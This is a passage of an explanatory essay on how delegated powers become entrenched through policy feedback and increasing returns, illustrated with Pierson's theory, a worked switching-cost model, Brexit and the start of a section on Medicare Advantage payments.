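# Policy feedback and reliance interests: why delegated powers become hard to take back

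## How a delegated power becomes hard to take back

Delegation means handing a decision or task to another body, firm or system while keeping the formal right to take it back. Parliaments delegate the setting of interest rates to central banks, ministries delegate the running of health plans to insurers, and public offices have begun to delegate some of their decisions to automated systems, including AI models. Revocation means taking such a power back, both in law and in practice. Over the years, a delegated power can become entrenched, which means that a legislature can still legally revoke it, but the political or practical consequences would be worse than any government will accept.

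A household can get into the same position. Two parents ask a grandmother to collect their children from school, an informal arrangement that they can end at any time. In the first month, ending it would take a few phone calls. Two years later, the mother has taken a job that ends at six, the parents have sold their second car, the after-school club has a waiting list, and the grandmother has given up her old flat for one near the school. The parents have the same right to end the arrangement, but they would now have to change a job or buy a car, and face the grandmother, who moved because she expected it to last. Lawyers call a stake like hers a reliance interest, and a decision-maker may have to consider it. Nobody in the family set out to make the arrangement permanent, but it became harder to end as they adapted to it.

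In a state, people who have adapted to a delegated power can also vote, lobby and sue. They form a dependent constituency, a group that has reason to defend an arrangement because its members' income, services or work depend on it.

### How a policy changes its own politics

The idea that policies create their own defenders is older than the term "policy feedback". In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote, in a book on tariffs, that "new policies create a new politics". Later scholars used "policy feedback" to describe how an existing policy changes the politics that later surround it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Paul Pierson, 1993) sorted their scattered claims into a scheme that the field still uses. Pierson wrote about public policies in general, mostly pensions and welfare, but delegating a decision to somebody else is also a policy.

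Pierson separates two mechanisms of policy feedback. Resource effects work through the money, access and incentives that a policy gives people. Interpretive effects work through what people learn from the policy, which shapes what they regard as normal, what they notice, and whom they thank or blame. He also asks whether each mechanism reaches government officials, organised groups or the wider public.

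Organised groups often form because of a policy. When Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, the veterans organised to demand even better ones, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol showed in one of the books that Pierson reviews. Swedish governments let trade unions administer unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. The political scientist Bo Rothstein found that union membership rose fast and settled at a higher level in the countries that chose this design. When a government depends on a group for information or skilled staff, that group also gains leverage over what the government does next. For example, a ministry that has handed a task to a contractor and let its own specialists go must ask the contractor how the task works before it can decide whether to take the task back.

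Among the wider public, the main resource effect is what Pierson calls lock-in. People respond to a policy by learning particular skills, buying particular goods or settling in particular places, and those commitments make any later change more disruptive. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged families and firms to settle in suburbs and rely on cars. This later limited governments' options even on energy and school desegregation.

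His strongest evidence comes from comparing two governments of similar outlook. Since 1939 Social Security, the American public pension, has paid current pensioners out of current contributions. To replace it with private savings, a government would have to ask workers to pay twice, once for their parents, who are too old to start saving, and once for themselves. Ronald Reagan's administration could not restructure the programme. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, and no earnings-related public pension had had time to mature. The double payment was therefore far smaller, and Margaret Thatcher's government moved a long way towards private provision. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and a British prime minister with a majority in the Commons meets fewer obstacles than an American president meets in Congress. But the double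 payment would be a financial obstacle to reform whatever voters thought about pensions, and it grows as the scheme matures.

Interpretive effects are harder to pin down. Officials tend to meet a new problem with a tool they already know, so after one social insurance scheme they may propose another. Experience can also turn people against a tool. Middle-class reformers saw the Civil War pensions as a scandal of patronage and resisted large federal spending programmes for decades. To analyse effects on the public, Pierson borrows two tests from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. An effect is visible if people notice it, and traceable if they can connect it to a government decision and to someone who made it. Both depend on the policy's design as well as its size. Effects are harder to trace when a long chain of causes separates decision from outcome, and delegation lengthens the chain.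 Someone whose claim a contractor has wrongly refused may blame only the contractor and not the minister who hired it, so the minister has less reason to revoke the contractor's power.

Pierson presented these ideas as hypotheses and said that testing them was beyond the scope of his essay. He also drew on economists' work on technology to give a brief initial explanation of why a policy keeps getting harder to change once it is in place.

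### Increasing returns

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) reserves the term "path dependence" for processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive than the alternatives. Many writers use the term more loosely to mean only that earlier events influence later ones, which is true of nearly everything. With increasing returns, the longer people follow a path, the harder it becomes to switch to an option that was once plausible.

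He illustrates the logic with the Polya urn, a model from probability theory. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red is always red's share of the balls in the urn. It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first ball drawn is red, and rises to 3/4 if the second is red too. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold three reds and one black, two of each, or one red and three blacks. All possible mixes remain equally likely at every later stage, so the final share of red may lie anywhere between almost nothing and almost everything. Within a single run, however, the share soon settles, because each draw changes it less as the urn fills. The first draw moves it from a half to two-thirds or one-third, while a draw from an urn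 with a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The economist W. Brian Arthur, on whose work on competing technologies Pierson relies, found four properties in processes with increasing returns:

- Unpredictability: early events are partly random and have large effects, so nobody can tell from the starting point which outcome will emerge.
- Inflexibility: the further the process has gone, the harder it is to shift. A subsidy to a rival technology does more good early than late.
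- Nonergodicity: accidents early in the sequence do not cancel out over time, because they feed into later choices.
- Potential path inefficiency: the outcome that becomes fixed may pay less in the long run than one that people passed over.

The urn is a limited model of revocation. Nobody in it tries to take balls out, and a red majority persists but does not tend to grow, because the next draw on average leaves the share of red unchanged. Pierson remarks that a process with only two possible end states is probably closer to most social cases. The urn does capture the importance of timing, since a small push at the start can have more effect than a large one later.

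Only some processes behave like this, and Arthur also named four conditions that produce increasing returns. The first is large set-up costs, because whoever paid them gains by spreading them over as much use as possible. The second is learning, because people get better at working with a system they use every day and improve it as they go. The third is coordination, which matters when an option becomes more valuable to each person as more people choose it. A car, for example, is more valuable when there are more roads, garages and filling stations. The fourth is adaptive expectations. When people would lose out by choosing an unpopular option, they try to choose the one they expect others to choose, which helps to make that expectation come true.

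The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four conditions, and Pierson extends the point to public policies. A delegation can meet them too. The body that receives the power pays to set itself up and learns by doing the work. Other offices fit their forms, budgets and timetables to its procedures. Once everyone expects the body to exist in ten years, they plan accordingly, which makes it more likely to last.

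Economists have disputed how much this matters even in markets. S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that an inferior path is a concern only if someone could have known at the time that another was better, and that in that case investors would have made money by backing the better option. Critics have also contested many of the standard examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard, denying that the better technology lost. Pierson grants that the argument about investors has considerable merit for firms choosing products. It has much less for institutions, because nobody can patent a better pension law or buy shares in one, and the markets that are supposed to correct mistakes themselves rest on institutions that no investor built. His argument about politics doesn't depend on the disputed technology examples.

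He also argues that politics is more prone to increasing returns than the economy. Political action is mostly collective, and people put effort into a party or a lobby when they expect others to do the same, so an organisation that survives its expensive first years tends to last. Skocpol counted 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled at least one per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups), and 26 of them were still above that threshold at the end of the 1990s. This high survival rate does not by itself prove that increasing returns were the cause. Laws also bind people who dislike them, whereas customers can leave a bad shop. Those who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Politics also has no equivalent of prices to signal failure, so people may sense that something works badly without being able to tell which part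 is at fault or what would work better.

Revocation is also politically unattractive because the difficulties of switching come at once and the benefits come later, often to a successor. When an adviser pressed David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, Stockman declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians who expect to lose office also deliberately write rules that their rivals will find hard to undo. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, observed that they often build "structures that even they cannot control".

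Governments have an advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at the same time. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to the metric system. But the cost of switching there was fairly low and the difficulty was mainly one of coordination. He doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force a change when the cost is high. In his account, change continues within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that keep the existing path in place. He had earlier applied the same reasoning to European integration, and Brexit later tested it unusually directly.

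### The objection from sunk costs

A reader who knows some economics will object that a rational decision-maker ignores money, skill and effort already spent, because no later choice can recover them. If entrenchment is only a reluctance to write off past spending, it is a mistake that a clear-headed government could simply stop making.

Pierson had invited the objection in 1993 by describing the commitments behind lock-in as sunk costs. By 2000 he thought the term unfortunate. He replied that past adaptations matter because they continue to yield benefits, and because the alternative may need massive new investment before it yields more. Suppose an office gets benefits worth 100 a year from its present arrangement and could get 110 from a better one, after spending 50 to set it up. Over four years the present arrangement brings 400 and the better one 390, so a perfectly rational office looking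 four years ahead will keep what it has. Over six years the figures are 600 and 610, so if it looks six years ahead it will switch. Neither calculation includes what the office originally spent on its present arrangement.

The relevant quantity is therefore the switching cost, which is what somebody must spend or lose from now on in order to move. It has two parts. The first is new spending on staff, equipment and the months when two systems run side by side. The second is the value that specialised investments lose when the arrangement they were made for ends. A clerk who spent two years mastering a contractor's software cannot get that time back, so it is irrelevant to any decision taken today. But her skill will earn her a wage for as long as the software stays in use, and revocation would destroy that future income. Because she bears this loss and the government does not, a minister will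 consider it only if she and others like her can exert pressure. The explanation must therefore include both the size of the investments and how well organised the people who made them are.

### How strongly the public responds

Pierson suspected in 1993 that effects on ordinary citizens might be "the most important political consequences of government growth". Researchers have since looked hard for these effects, and their findings support a more modest claim.

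The best-known case is again Social Security. The political scientist Andrea Campbell showed in 2003 how the programme helped make older Americans the most politically active age group. It gave them income and free time, tied their well-being to government decisions, and made them a group that parties and lobbies could appeal to. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare (the public health insurance for the elderly) in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group to write to their representatives in large numbers, and their letters helped defeat the cuts.

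Few programmes have had effects on that scale. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, converted the results of 65 published studies to a comparable form and found that they varied greatly in what they measured and in how much policies had affected the public. The effects were greater for political participation and engagement than for other outcomes. Some of the most reliable estimates come from Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Because chance decided who got a place, a difference in voting between winners and losers can be attributed to the programme. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein reported in 2019 that Medicaid raised turnout in the 2008 presidential election by 7 per cent, and by 18 per cent among men. The effect soon faded. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues (2020) examined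 all the coverage provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, and found only a small rise in turnout, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Attitudes can be even harder to change. In 1996 Congress put time limits and work requirements on cash welfare, much as the public had wanted, but Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found that Americans thought no better of the programme or its recipients afterwards. In several countries, voters have reacted to higher public spending by wanting less of it.

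However, a government that looks at average opinion before it proposes revocation may underestimate the resistance it will meet. Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton (2021) compared states that had expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act with states that had not. Approval of the law was higher in the expansion states, but only after the 2016 election had made repeal a serious prospect. People who take a benefit for granted may say little about it until someone proposes to remove it.

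### When feedback fails or turns against the arrangement

Campbell has criticized much of this literature because scholars tended to pick cases in which feedback had plainly occurred. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and Zelizer quote her remark and examine cases in which it had not. They argue that the power of policies to remake politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested".

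Some arrangements hand out too little to create defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes in Congress, its sponsors extended eligibility to 227 congressional districts without adding money. No constituency cared enough about its small share to fight for it, and within a few years the programme had been absorbed into another funding stream. Delaying benefits can do similar harm. Social Security later became the textbook case of entrenchment, but it was in some danger in its early years and its supporters had to repair it. Under the original Act, workers were to pay contributions from 1937, but nobody would draw a monthly pension until 1942. Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, yet in the mid-1940s the programme's advocates still feared for its survival. In 1950 Congress made benefits much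 more generous.

Opponents of a policy also try to influence its feedback. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which added coverage for prescription drugs and charged better-off pensioners an extra premium of up to $800 a year. Critics falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year after passing it.

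Patashnik and Zelizer report an estimate by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that an American spending programme has a one per cent risk of termination in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. The estimate refutes the old belief that government programmes are immortal. It also implies that about nine in ten survive that first decade, when they are most vulnerable, so termination is still the exception that needs explaining.

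The two authors' forecast shows how difficult prediction is here. They thought the Affordable Care Act's achievements would be secure only after years of hard administrative work and, most likely, a Democratic victory in 2016. The Republicans won that election, but their attempt to repeal the law failed in the Senate the following year.

Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish weak feedback, which leaves an arrangement without defenders, from self-undermining feedback, which weakens it by, for example, creating losers who organise against it. Model Cities suffered from weak feedback, while the Catastrophic Coverage Act suffered from the self-undermining kind. The losers may emerge only later. European support for biofuels at first united farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. The political scientist Grace Skogstad found that part of this coalition turned against the policy as its effects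 on land use and food prices became clearer, and the European Union reduced its support without abolishing it. Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback were both at work, and the balance between them had shifted. Jonathan Oberlander and Kent Weaver argue in their 2015 work on the Affordable Care Act that this balance is what matters politically. A delegation can therefore gain dependants and enemies at the same time, so counting only its dependants will not show how secure it is.

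### Speed and strength in a worked example

A simple model helps to separate two things that the word "dependence" runs together: how fast it forms and how strong it becomes. The following case and all its numbers are invented. A county hands the processing of its benefit claims to a contractor. It later turns out that taking the work back would save 10 million a year. The politician in charge looks four years ahead, to the next election, and so counts a gain of 40 million. Revocation happens if

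yearly gain × horizon > S(t)

where S(t) is the switching cost after t years:

S(t) = S0 + M(1 − e^(−kt))

S0 is the switching cost on the first day, here a termination fee of 5 million. M is the most that dependence can add to that cost. Dependence grows as the county's own staff leave, other offices adapt to the contractor's systems, and landlords and claimants organise their affairs around its payment dates. For simplicity, the model also expresses the political cost of angering landlords and claimants in money. The rate k determines how fast the added cost grows. At k = 0.2 it reaches half of M after about three and a half years, and at k = 0.8 after about ten months.

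If M is 60 million, revocation stops being worthwhile when S(t) reaches 40 million, which happens when 60(1 − e^(−kt)) = 35. Solving for t gives t = ln(2.4)/k, which is about 4.4 years at k = 0.2 and 1.1 years at k = 0.8. If M is only 30 million, the switching cost can never exceed 35 million, so revocation is always worthwhile, however fast dependence forms.

| Most that dependence can add (M) | Chance closes at k = 0.2 | Chance closes at k = 0.8 |
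|---|---|---|
| 60 million | after 4.4 years | after 1.1 years |
| 36 million | after 17.9 years | after 4.5 years |
| 30 million | never | never |

M therefore determines whether the arrangement becomes entrenched, and k determines how long the county has to change its mind. Speed matters only when M is large enough for entrenchment to occur, because a county that reviews its contracts every three years would then catch the slow case in time but miss the fast one.

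The politician's time horizon matters as much as either. With M at 60 million, six and a half years of savings would cover the county's switching cost even at its highest, so a politician who looked eight years ahead would count a gain of 80 million and could revoke at any time. One who looked only two years ahead would lose the chance after about 17 months, even at the slower rate. A politician with a four-year horizon can thus keep an arrangement that one with a longer horizon would end, which is a small example of Arthur's path inefficiency.

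Self-undermining feedback changes the other side of the inequality, the gain from taking the work back. If the contractor's errors mount until taking the work back is worth 17 million a year, the four-year gain rises to 68 million. That exceeds the highest possible switching cost of 65 million, so taking the work back becomes worthwhile again. Real dependence will not follow so smooth a curve. Where coordination matters most, it may build slowly, then rise steeply once enough others have joined. A real minister also has to guess k and M from the available evidence.

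According to this theory, anyone who wants to know whether a delegated power can still be taken back has to find out who came to depend on it, what they had invested in it, what they expected of its future, and how fast all this built up. They also have to find out what happened when somebody tried to reverse the delegation.

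## European integration and Brexit

Pierson's own test case was the European Community, the organisation at the core of what is now the European Union. Its member states had delegated work, in particular to the European Commission, which drafts legislation, and the European Court of Justice, which rules on what the treaties and laws require. National ministers, meeting in the Council, still voted on the laws. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, asked why these governments nevertheless controlled less of European policy than they had intended. A journal published a revised version of the essay in 1996.

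He conceded that on any given day ministers look firmly in charge and pursue what they see as their own interests. Their loss of control becomes apparent only over years, in the long intervals between major treaties.

### How governments lose control

Pierson gives four reasons. Heads of government want to win elections, so they care more about how a decision will soon benefit them than about its effect on national sovereignty in twenty years. Decisions also have unintended consequences, which multiply as the Community takes on more subjects. Governments change, and each new one inherits the *acquis communautaire*, the accumulated body of Community law and practice, whether or not it would have agreed to it. Finally, firms and individuals adapt to the rules, and this lock-in makes leaving harder.

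He thought the history of equal pay illustrated all of this. During the negotiations for the 1957 Treaty of Rome, France wanted common social standards and Germany did not. Germany won, and France got Article 119, a promise of equal pay for equal work that the negotiators regarded as a face-saving gesture. The article went unused for almost two decades. In the 1970s, as women's movements gathered strength, ministers wanted an inexpensive way to respond and passed directives that gave the promise legal content. After 1980 governments moved to the right and became reluctant to go further, but by then the Court was turning the article and the directives into detailed duties for employers and pension schemes. An Irish parliamentary committee concluded in 1984 that, after farmers, working women had probably gained most from Ireland's membership.

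Governments could still rein in the Court when enough money was at stake. Its *Barber* judgment required equal retirement ages in occupational pensions, and estimates of the cost of applying this retroactively ran as high as £40 billion in Britain alone. The member states unanimously added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to limit the cost. Pierson expected such reversals to be rare. Member states needed unanimity to take back powers through institutional reform, whereas a committee of the US Congress needs only a simple majority to discipline an agency, and only the Commission could propose new legislation. Member states also had to consider whether curbing the Commission or the Court would endanger the single market, which firms had by then built into their plans.

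At Maastricht in 1991, John Major's Conservative government refused even a diluted clause on social policy, and the other eleven members signed a more ambitious protocol without Britain. Pierson thought Major had traded long-term control for a short-term success with the right wing of his party. He predicted that a single Labour victory would take Britain into the protocol, and that no later government could reverse that without a constitutional crisis in Europe. Labour won in 1997 and signed up. Conservative prime ministers governed from 2010, but Britain remained bound by these commitments until it left the Union.

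Pierson wrote that sovereign states remained free to tear up treaties, but that exit had become "virtually unthinkable" for members of the Community because they stood to lose more and more by leaving.

### The intergovernmentalist reply

Pierson was arguing against the intergovernmentalists, who saw the Community as a forum in which governments bargain and remain in command. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, a leading intergovernmentalist, argued in 1993 that governments accept European institutions only if these strengthen their control over domestic affairs. In this view, the Commission and the Court are tools that make agreements easier to reach and harder to break. Governments weigh those benefits against any loss of autonomy before they sign, so a theory of integration mainly has to explain the major treaties. Developments between treaties carry out terms that governments have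 already chosen.

The political scientist Lisa Martin added that a government that rarely intervenes may still be in full control. If the Commission expects ministers to punish it for overstepping, it will stay within limits they accept. Ministers need not watch it every day, because aggrieved firms and lobby groups will alert them when something goes wrong.

The dispute is hard to settle because an obedient Commission and an unsupervised one can look the same from outside. The best evidence for Pierson is probably Moravcsik's concession that the Court had gone well beyond what most governments had foreseen or wanted. Pierson also complained that, after the event, scholars can nearly always find a set of preferences that makes an outcome look intended.

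His own account has a similar weakness. He argued that lock-in often leads to an absence of conflict, because nobody proposes an option that has become too difficult. But people who are happy with an arrangement don't propose leaving it either. He also admitted that it is often hard to tell how much past commitments influence a current decision. A better test required a member state to try to leave.

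### Why those who depended on membership lost the vote

When Pierson wrote, the treaties contained no procedure for leaving. Since 2009 Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union has allowed a member to give notice and leave after two years, with or without an agreement. A government therefore needed every other member's consent to take back some powers and remain a member, but not to leave.

The Conservative prime minister David Cameron tried partial revocation. Pierson had noted in 1994 that governments could generally no longer restrict social benefits to their own citizens because of the Court's rulings on the free movement of workers. Two decades later this was one of Cameron's main grievances, but in February 2016 he won only a temporary right to limit in-work benefits for new arrivals. The difficulty of taking back some powers may have made leaving the EU more attractive to voters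 who would have settled for less.

Cameron wanted Britain to stay in the EU, but in 2013 he promised a referendum on membership, largely to manage his divided party and contain UKIP, a rival party that campaigned for exit. Pierson argues that short electoral horizons lead governments to give power away. A similar calculation led Cameron's government to put Britain's membership at risk.

Many people and firms depended on membership. Manufacturers sold to the rest of the Union without customs checks, and many employers relied on European workers. Farmers received about £3 billion a year in European subsidies, and around three million citizens of other member states had settled in Britain. As the theory would predict, most large business organisations and trade unions campaigned to remain. The government did too, but 52 per cent of voters chose to leave in June 2016.

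Part of the explanation is who could vote. Residents from other member states could not, except for Irish, Maltese and Cypriot citizens. Britons who had lived abroad for more than 15 years could not vote either. These groups had organised their lives around free movement. The margin was about 1.3 million votes, so their exclusion may have affected the result, though nobody knows how many would have voted.

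A referendum also gives little weight to how much each party has at stake. A car maker with billions invested can lobby a minister, but it has no vote, and its workers may not connect their jobs with membership. Sunderland, whose Nissan plant exported heavily to the rest of the Union, voted 61 per cent to leave. Most voters in Cornwall also voted to leave, although it was one of the English areas that received the most European development money. Such benefits were neither very visible nor easily traceable, by Arnold's two tests. Leave campaigners also promised that a British government would keep paying farm subsidies, which gave farmers less reason to defend the Union that funded them.

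Immigration was much easier to see and to trace to a decision. When eight central and eastern European countries joined in 2004, Britain was one of only three existing members to open its labour market to their citizens immediately. Research for the Home Office, which assumed that other large members would do the same, had suggested net immigration of 5,000 to 13,000 a year. The 2011 census counted 579,000 people born in Poland in England and Wales, ten times as many as in 2001. Newcomers who built their lives in Britain depended on membership, but their arrival turned some existing residents against it. This self-undermining feedback began with the kind of unintended consequence that Pierson had described.

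### What leaving has cost

Britain left the EU in January 2020 and, after a transition period, left the single market and customs union at the start of 2021. A trade agreement kept most trade free of tariffs, but exporters now faced customs declarations, product checks and veterinary certificates.

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 British GDP was 6 to 8 per cent lower than it would have been inside the Union. The revised version puts the loss of investment at 12 to 13 per cent, narrowing an earlier estimate of 12 to 18, and the losses of employment and productivity at 3 to 4 per cent each.

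*Brexit's slow‑burn hit to the UK economy* explains the two methods behind the GDP figures. The first compared Britain with 33 other advanced economies, weighted in five different ways, and gave a shortfall of about 8 per cent. The second compared British firms by their dependence on the Union before the vote. The economists measured each firm's dependence by averaging six things: its share of exports to the Union, its share of imports from the Union, its reliance on European workers, its exposure to European regulation, its share of directors from other member states, and European ownership. The more dependent firms grew faster than the rest before 2016 but more slowly after the vote, which implied a loss of about 6 per cent.

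In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, the economist Julian Jessop disputes the comparison between countries. In one version, the United States has 61 per cent of the weight in the estimate of how Britain would have done inside the EU. Jessop points out that the United States has had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. Britain's growth per head has been similar to that of France and Germany. This is a serious objection to the 8 per cent figure, even though the five weightings gave broadly similar results. It does not affect the comparison between firms, which uses no foreign data. That comparison has a different weakness, because it assumes Brexit did not affect firms without European ties. Those firms may have lost customers or found it easier to hire.

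The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy* lists other methods used by official and independent forecasters, including the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's fiscal watchdog, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR).

| Estimate | Loss compared with staying in | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, countries | GDP per head about 8% lower by 2025 | Britain against 33 advanced economies |
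| Bloom and colleagues, firms | GDP about 6% lower by 2023 | Firms with strong European ties against firms with weak ones |
| OBR | Productivity 4% lower in the long run | Evidence from past trade deals |
| NIESR | GDP per head 2–3% lower by 2023, 5–6% by 2035 | Economic model with less trade, lower productivity and more uncertainty |

The estimates cover different dates and quantities, but all point to a substantial loss. Young (2026), in *Brexit knocked 6% off the UK economy*, reports that about half of the damage Bloom and colleagues found came from shock and uncertainty, and the rest from trade barriers. The length of the process added to the damage from uncertainty. NBER's *Measuring Brexit’s Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* (2026) records that 55 per cent of firms named Brexit among their three main sources of uncertainty in 2019, and that nearly one in ten finance chiefs spent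 six or more hours a week preparing for it between 2017 and 2020. The trade barriers are a continuing cost. Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, estimate that exports to the Union are about 12 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and imports about 16 per cent lower. They attribute most of the loss to leaving the single market, with its shared product rules, and less to leaving the customs union.

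Economists gave voters a fairly accurate warning before the referendum. They forecast an average long-run loss of 4 per cent, and Bloom and colleagues found a loss of 4 to 6 per cent by 2021. But the damage was hard to see in 2017 and 2018, when Britain could most easily have changed course.

### Keeping European rules after leaving

A country can revoke a delegation and still rely on the body it delegated to. Britain revoked the Union's power to legislate for it, but Parliament had arranged in 2018 to copy existing European law into domestic law. When the transition ended, most businesses therefore faced largely the same domestic rules as the day before, although cross-border trade had changed. Northern Ireland continued to follow much of the Union's law on goods directly, to avoid checks on its land border with the Republic.

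In September 2022 Liz Truss's government introduced a bill to end this reliance all at once. Any retained European law that ministers had not saved or replaced would expire at the end of 2023. Officials would therefore have to justify keeping each law, rather than justify repealing it as they normally would. They did not know how many laws there were. A first count in 2022 had found about 2,400, and by May 2023 the figure had doubled. Employers, trade unions and environmental groups objected to the uncertainty.

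In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, who had supported Brexit, abandoned the plan. She said departments were focused on preserving laws to reduce legal risk when they should have been reforming them. The final Act revoked 587 laws, many of them obsolete, and left the rest in force until ministers decided otherwise. But it ended the special status of European law, so retained rules no longer override British statutes. The government took back legal authority much faster than it could replace the rules.

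The CE mark has a similar history. A manufacturer puts it on a toy or a machine to declare that the product meets European rules. Britain created its own UKCA mark in 2021 and planned to stop accepting the CE mark in most sectors a year later. It postponed the deadline to the start of 2023, then to the end of 2024, and in August 2023 announced that it would recognise the CE mark indefinitely for 18 sets of product regulations. The Union does not accept the UKCA mark, so a firm selling in both markets needed the CE mark anyway, and requiring a second mark would have raised its costs without giving it access to another market. This is the coordination effect in Arthur's list of conditions, and it was strong enough that the government gave up making the UKCA mark compulsory for these products, even though it had full legal power to do so.

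By late 2026 the government was moving towards closer alignment with the Union. At a summit on 20 November, the two sides announced agreements on food and agricultural standards and on linking their emissions trading schemes, under which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon. Fella (2026), in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, explains that Britain would commit to "dynamic alignment", which means updating its rules in these areas when the Union changes its own. Britain could contribute views while the Union prepares a law but would have no vote on it. If Britain refused to adopt a new rule, the Union could take temporary countermeasures. An independent tribunal would settle disputes, with the Court of Justice interpreting European law.

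In these fields Britain would therefore have less influence over the rules than it had as a member. The texts are still drafts, and both sides must ratify them. The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) gives expected start dates of 1 January 2028 for the emissions link and 1 March 2028 for the food agreement. It projects that the food agreement will add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040, and lists Tesco, Asda and other large retailers among its supporters. Farmers are more divided. *Dynamic alignment with EU rulebook is fraught with danger* (Clarke, 2026) reports reactions ranging from "win win" to outright hostility.

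Some businesses have also begun to adapt to rules that Britain introduced after leaving the EU. The Cabinet Office lists transition periods for pesticides, organic products and precision breeding, a form of gene editing that England has regulated more lightly than the EU.

The food agreement also includes a switching cost. Either side may terminate it, but Fella notes that a side that does so in the first ten years must normally pay the other's costs of rebuilding the border checks that the agreement had made unnecessary. Termination would also end a separate scheme for young people to live and work abroad. According to Euronews' *UK-EU food deal carries exit penalty, legal text shows* (2026), the Conservatives and Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, have signalled that they would consider undoing the government's new arrangements with the Union if they win the 2029 election. The payment protects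 the Union from the cost of a British withdrawal, and it would be due in the period when a new British government would be most likely to withdraw. The obligation lapses after ten years, but by then exporters on both sides may have adapted so much that termination would be expensive even without it.

### Which parts of the theory survive

Britain held an earlier referendum on membership in 1975, when it had belonged to the Community for only two years and few firms had reorganised around it. Two-thirds of voters chose to stay. In 2016, when leaving was almost certainly far more expensive, a majority chose to leave. Brexit therefore shows that a high cost of exit can coexist with weak political support for membership. Pierson was right that exit would be very costly, but wrong to infer that this made it unthinkable. Brexit does not prove that the cost rose steadily, because no comparable estimate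 exists of what exit would have cost in 1975.

Brexit hardly fits the intergovernmentalist theory that governments foresee and control what they delegate. Britain's formal right to leave did prove decisive, as intergovernmentalists can argue, but the government that called the referendum opposed exit, as did most members of Parliament. Pierson's account of the mechanisms fits better. Short horizons, unintended consequences and changing preferences all contributed to Brexit, although he had used them to explain why integration was hard to reverse.

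Leaving was also relatively easy for Britain because it had kept its own currency and border controls. Greece had adopted the euro, and in July 2015 its voters rejected international bailout terms by 61 to 39 per cent. About a week later their government accepted similarly harsh terms rather than risk losing the euro. The two cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that the damage from leaving constrains a government more when it would come within days than when it would build up over a decade.

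Leaving has in turn become difficult to reverse. The Next Web's *The Brexit bill comes due* reports that 57 per cent of Britons now think it was wrong to leave. The Clark Center's *Brexit* describes a survey of leading economists in which 74 per cent of the European panel and 64 per cent of the American panel agreed that Britain would be substantially richer in ten years if it began rejoining now. But if Britain applied to rejoin, it would have no guarantee of recovering its old exemptions, including the one from the euro. The Clark Center's columnist also doubts that even voters who regret Brexit would welcome another argument about it soon.

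## Medicare Advantage: private insurers running a public programme

Medicare is the American public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Those who depend on its delegation to private insurers vote in large numbers, whereas many of the people who depended most on Britain's membership of the European Union had no vote on it. Some of the largest American companies also depend on the delegation.

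Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals a set price for each service. Beneficiaries can instead join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and the insurer must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers. The insurer decides which doctors are in its network and often requires approval before it pays for a treatment. Morgan and Campbell, in *The Delegated Welfare State* (2011), call this "delegated governance", because private firms receive authority over people's benefits along with public money.

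*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, an independent body that advises Congress, projects that the government will pay private insurers $615 billion in 2026 to run Medicare Advantage plans. More than half of eligible beneficiaries are in these plans. Congress could end the arrangement by passing an ordinary law.

### How Medicare pays the insurers

The law sets a benchmark for each county, which is the most that Medicare will pay for a member of average health. This is between 95 and 115 per cent of what traditional Medicare spends on an average beneficiary there, with higher percentages for low-spending counties. Each insurer bids the amount it would accept to provide the standard benefits. If the bid is below the benchmark, as nearly all are, the insurer receives its bid plus a rebate, usually 65 or 70 per cent of the difference. It must spend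 the rebate on extra benefits or lower charges, although part can go to administration and profit.

Suppose traditional Medicare spends $1,000 a month on an average beneficiary in a county where the benchmark is 115 per cent of that, or $1,150. An insurer bids $950, which is $200 below the benchmark. It receives its bid plus 65 per cent of the difference, or $130, for a total of $1,080. The government therefore pays $80 more than it would have spent under traditional Medicare, even though the insurer bid $50 less than traditional Medicare spends to provide the standard benefits.

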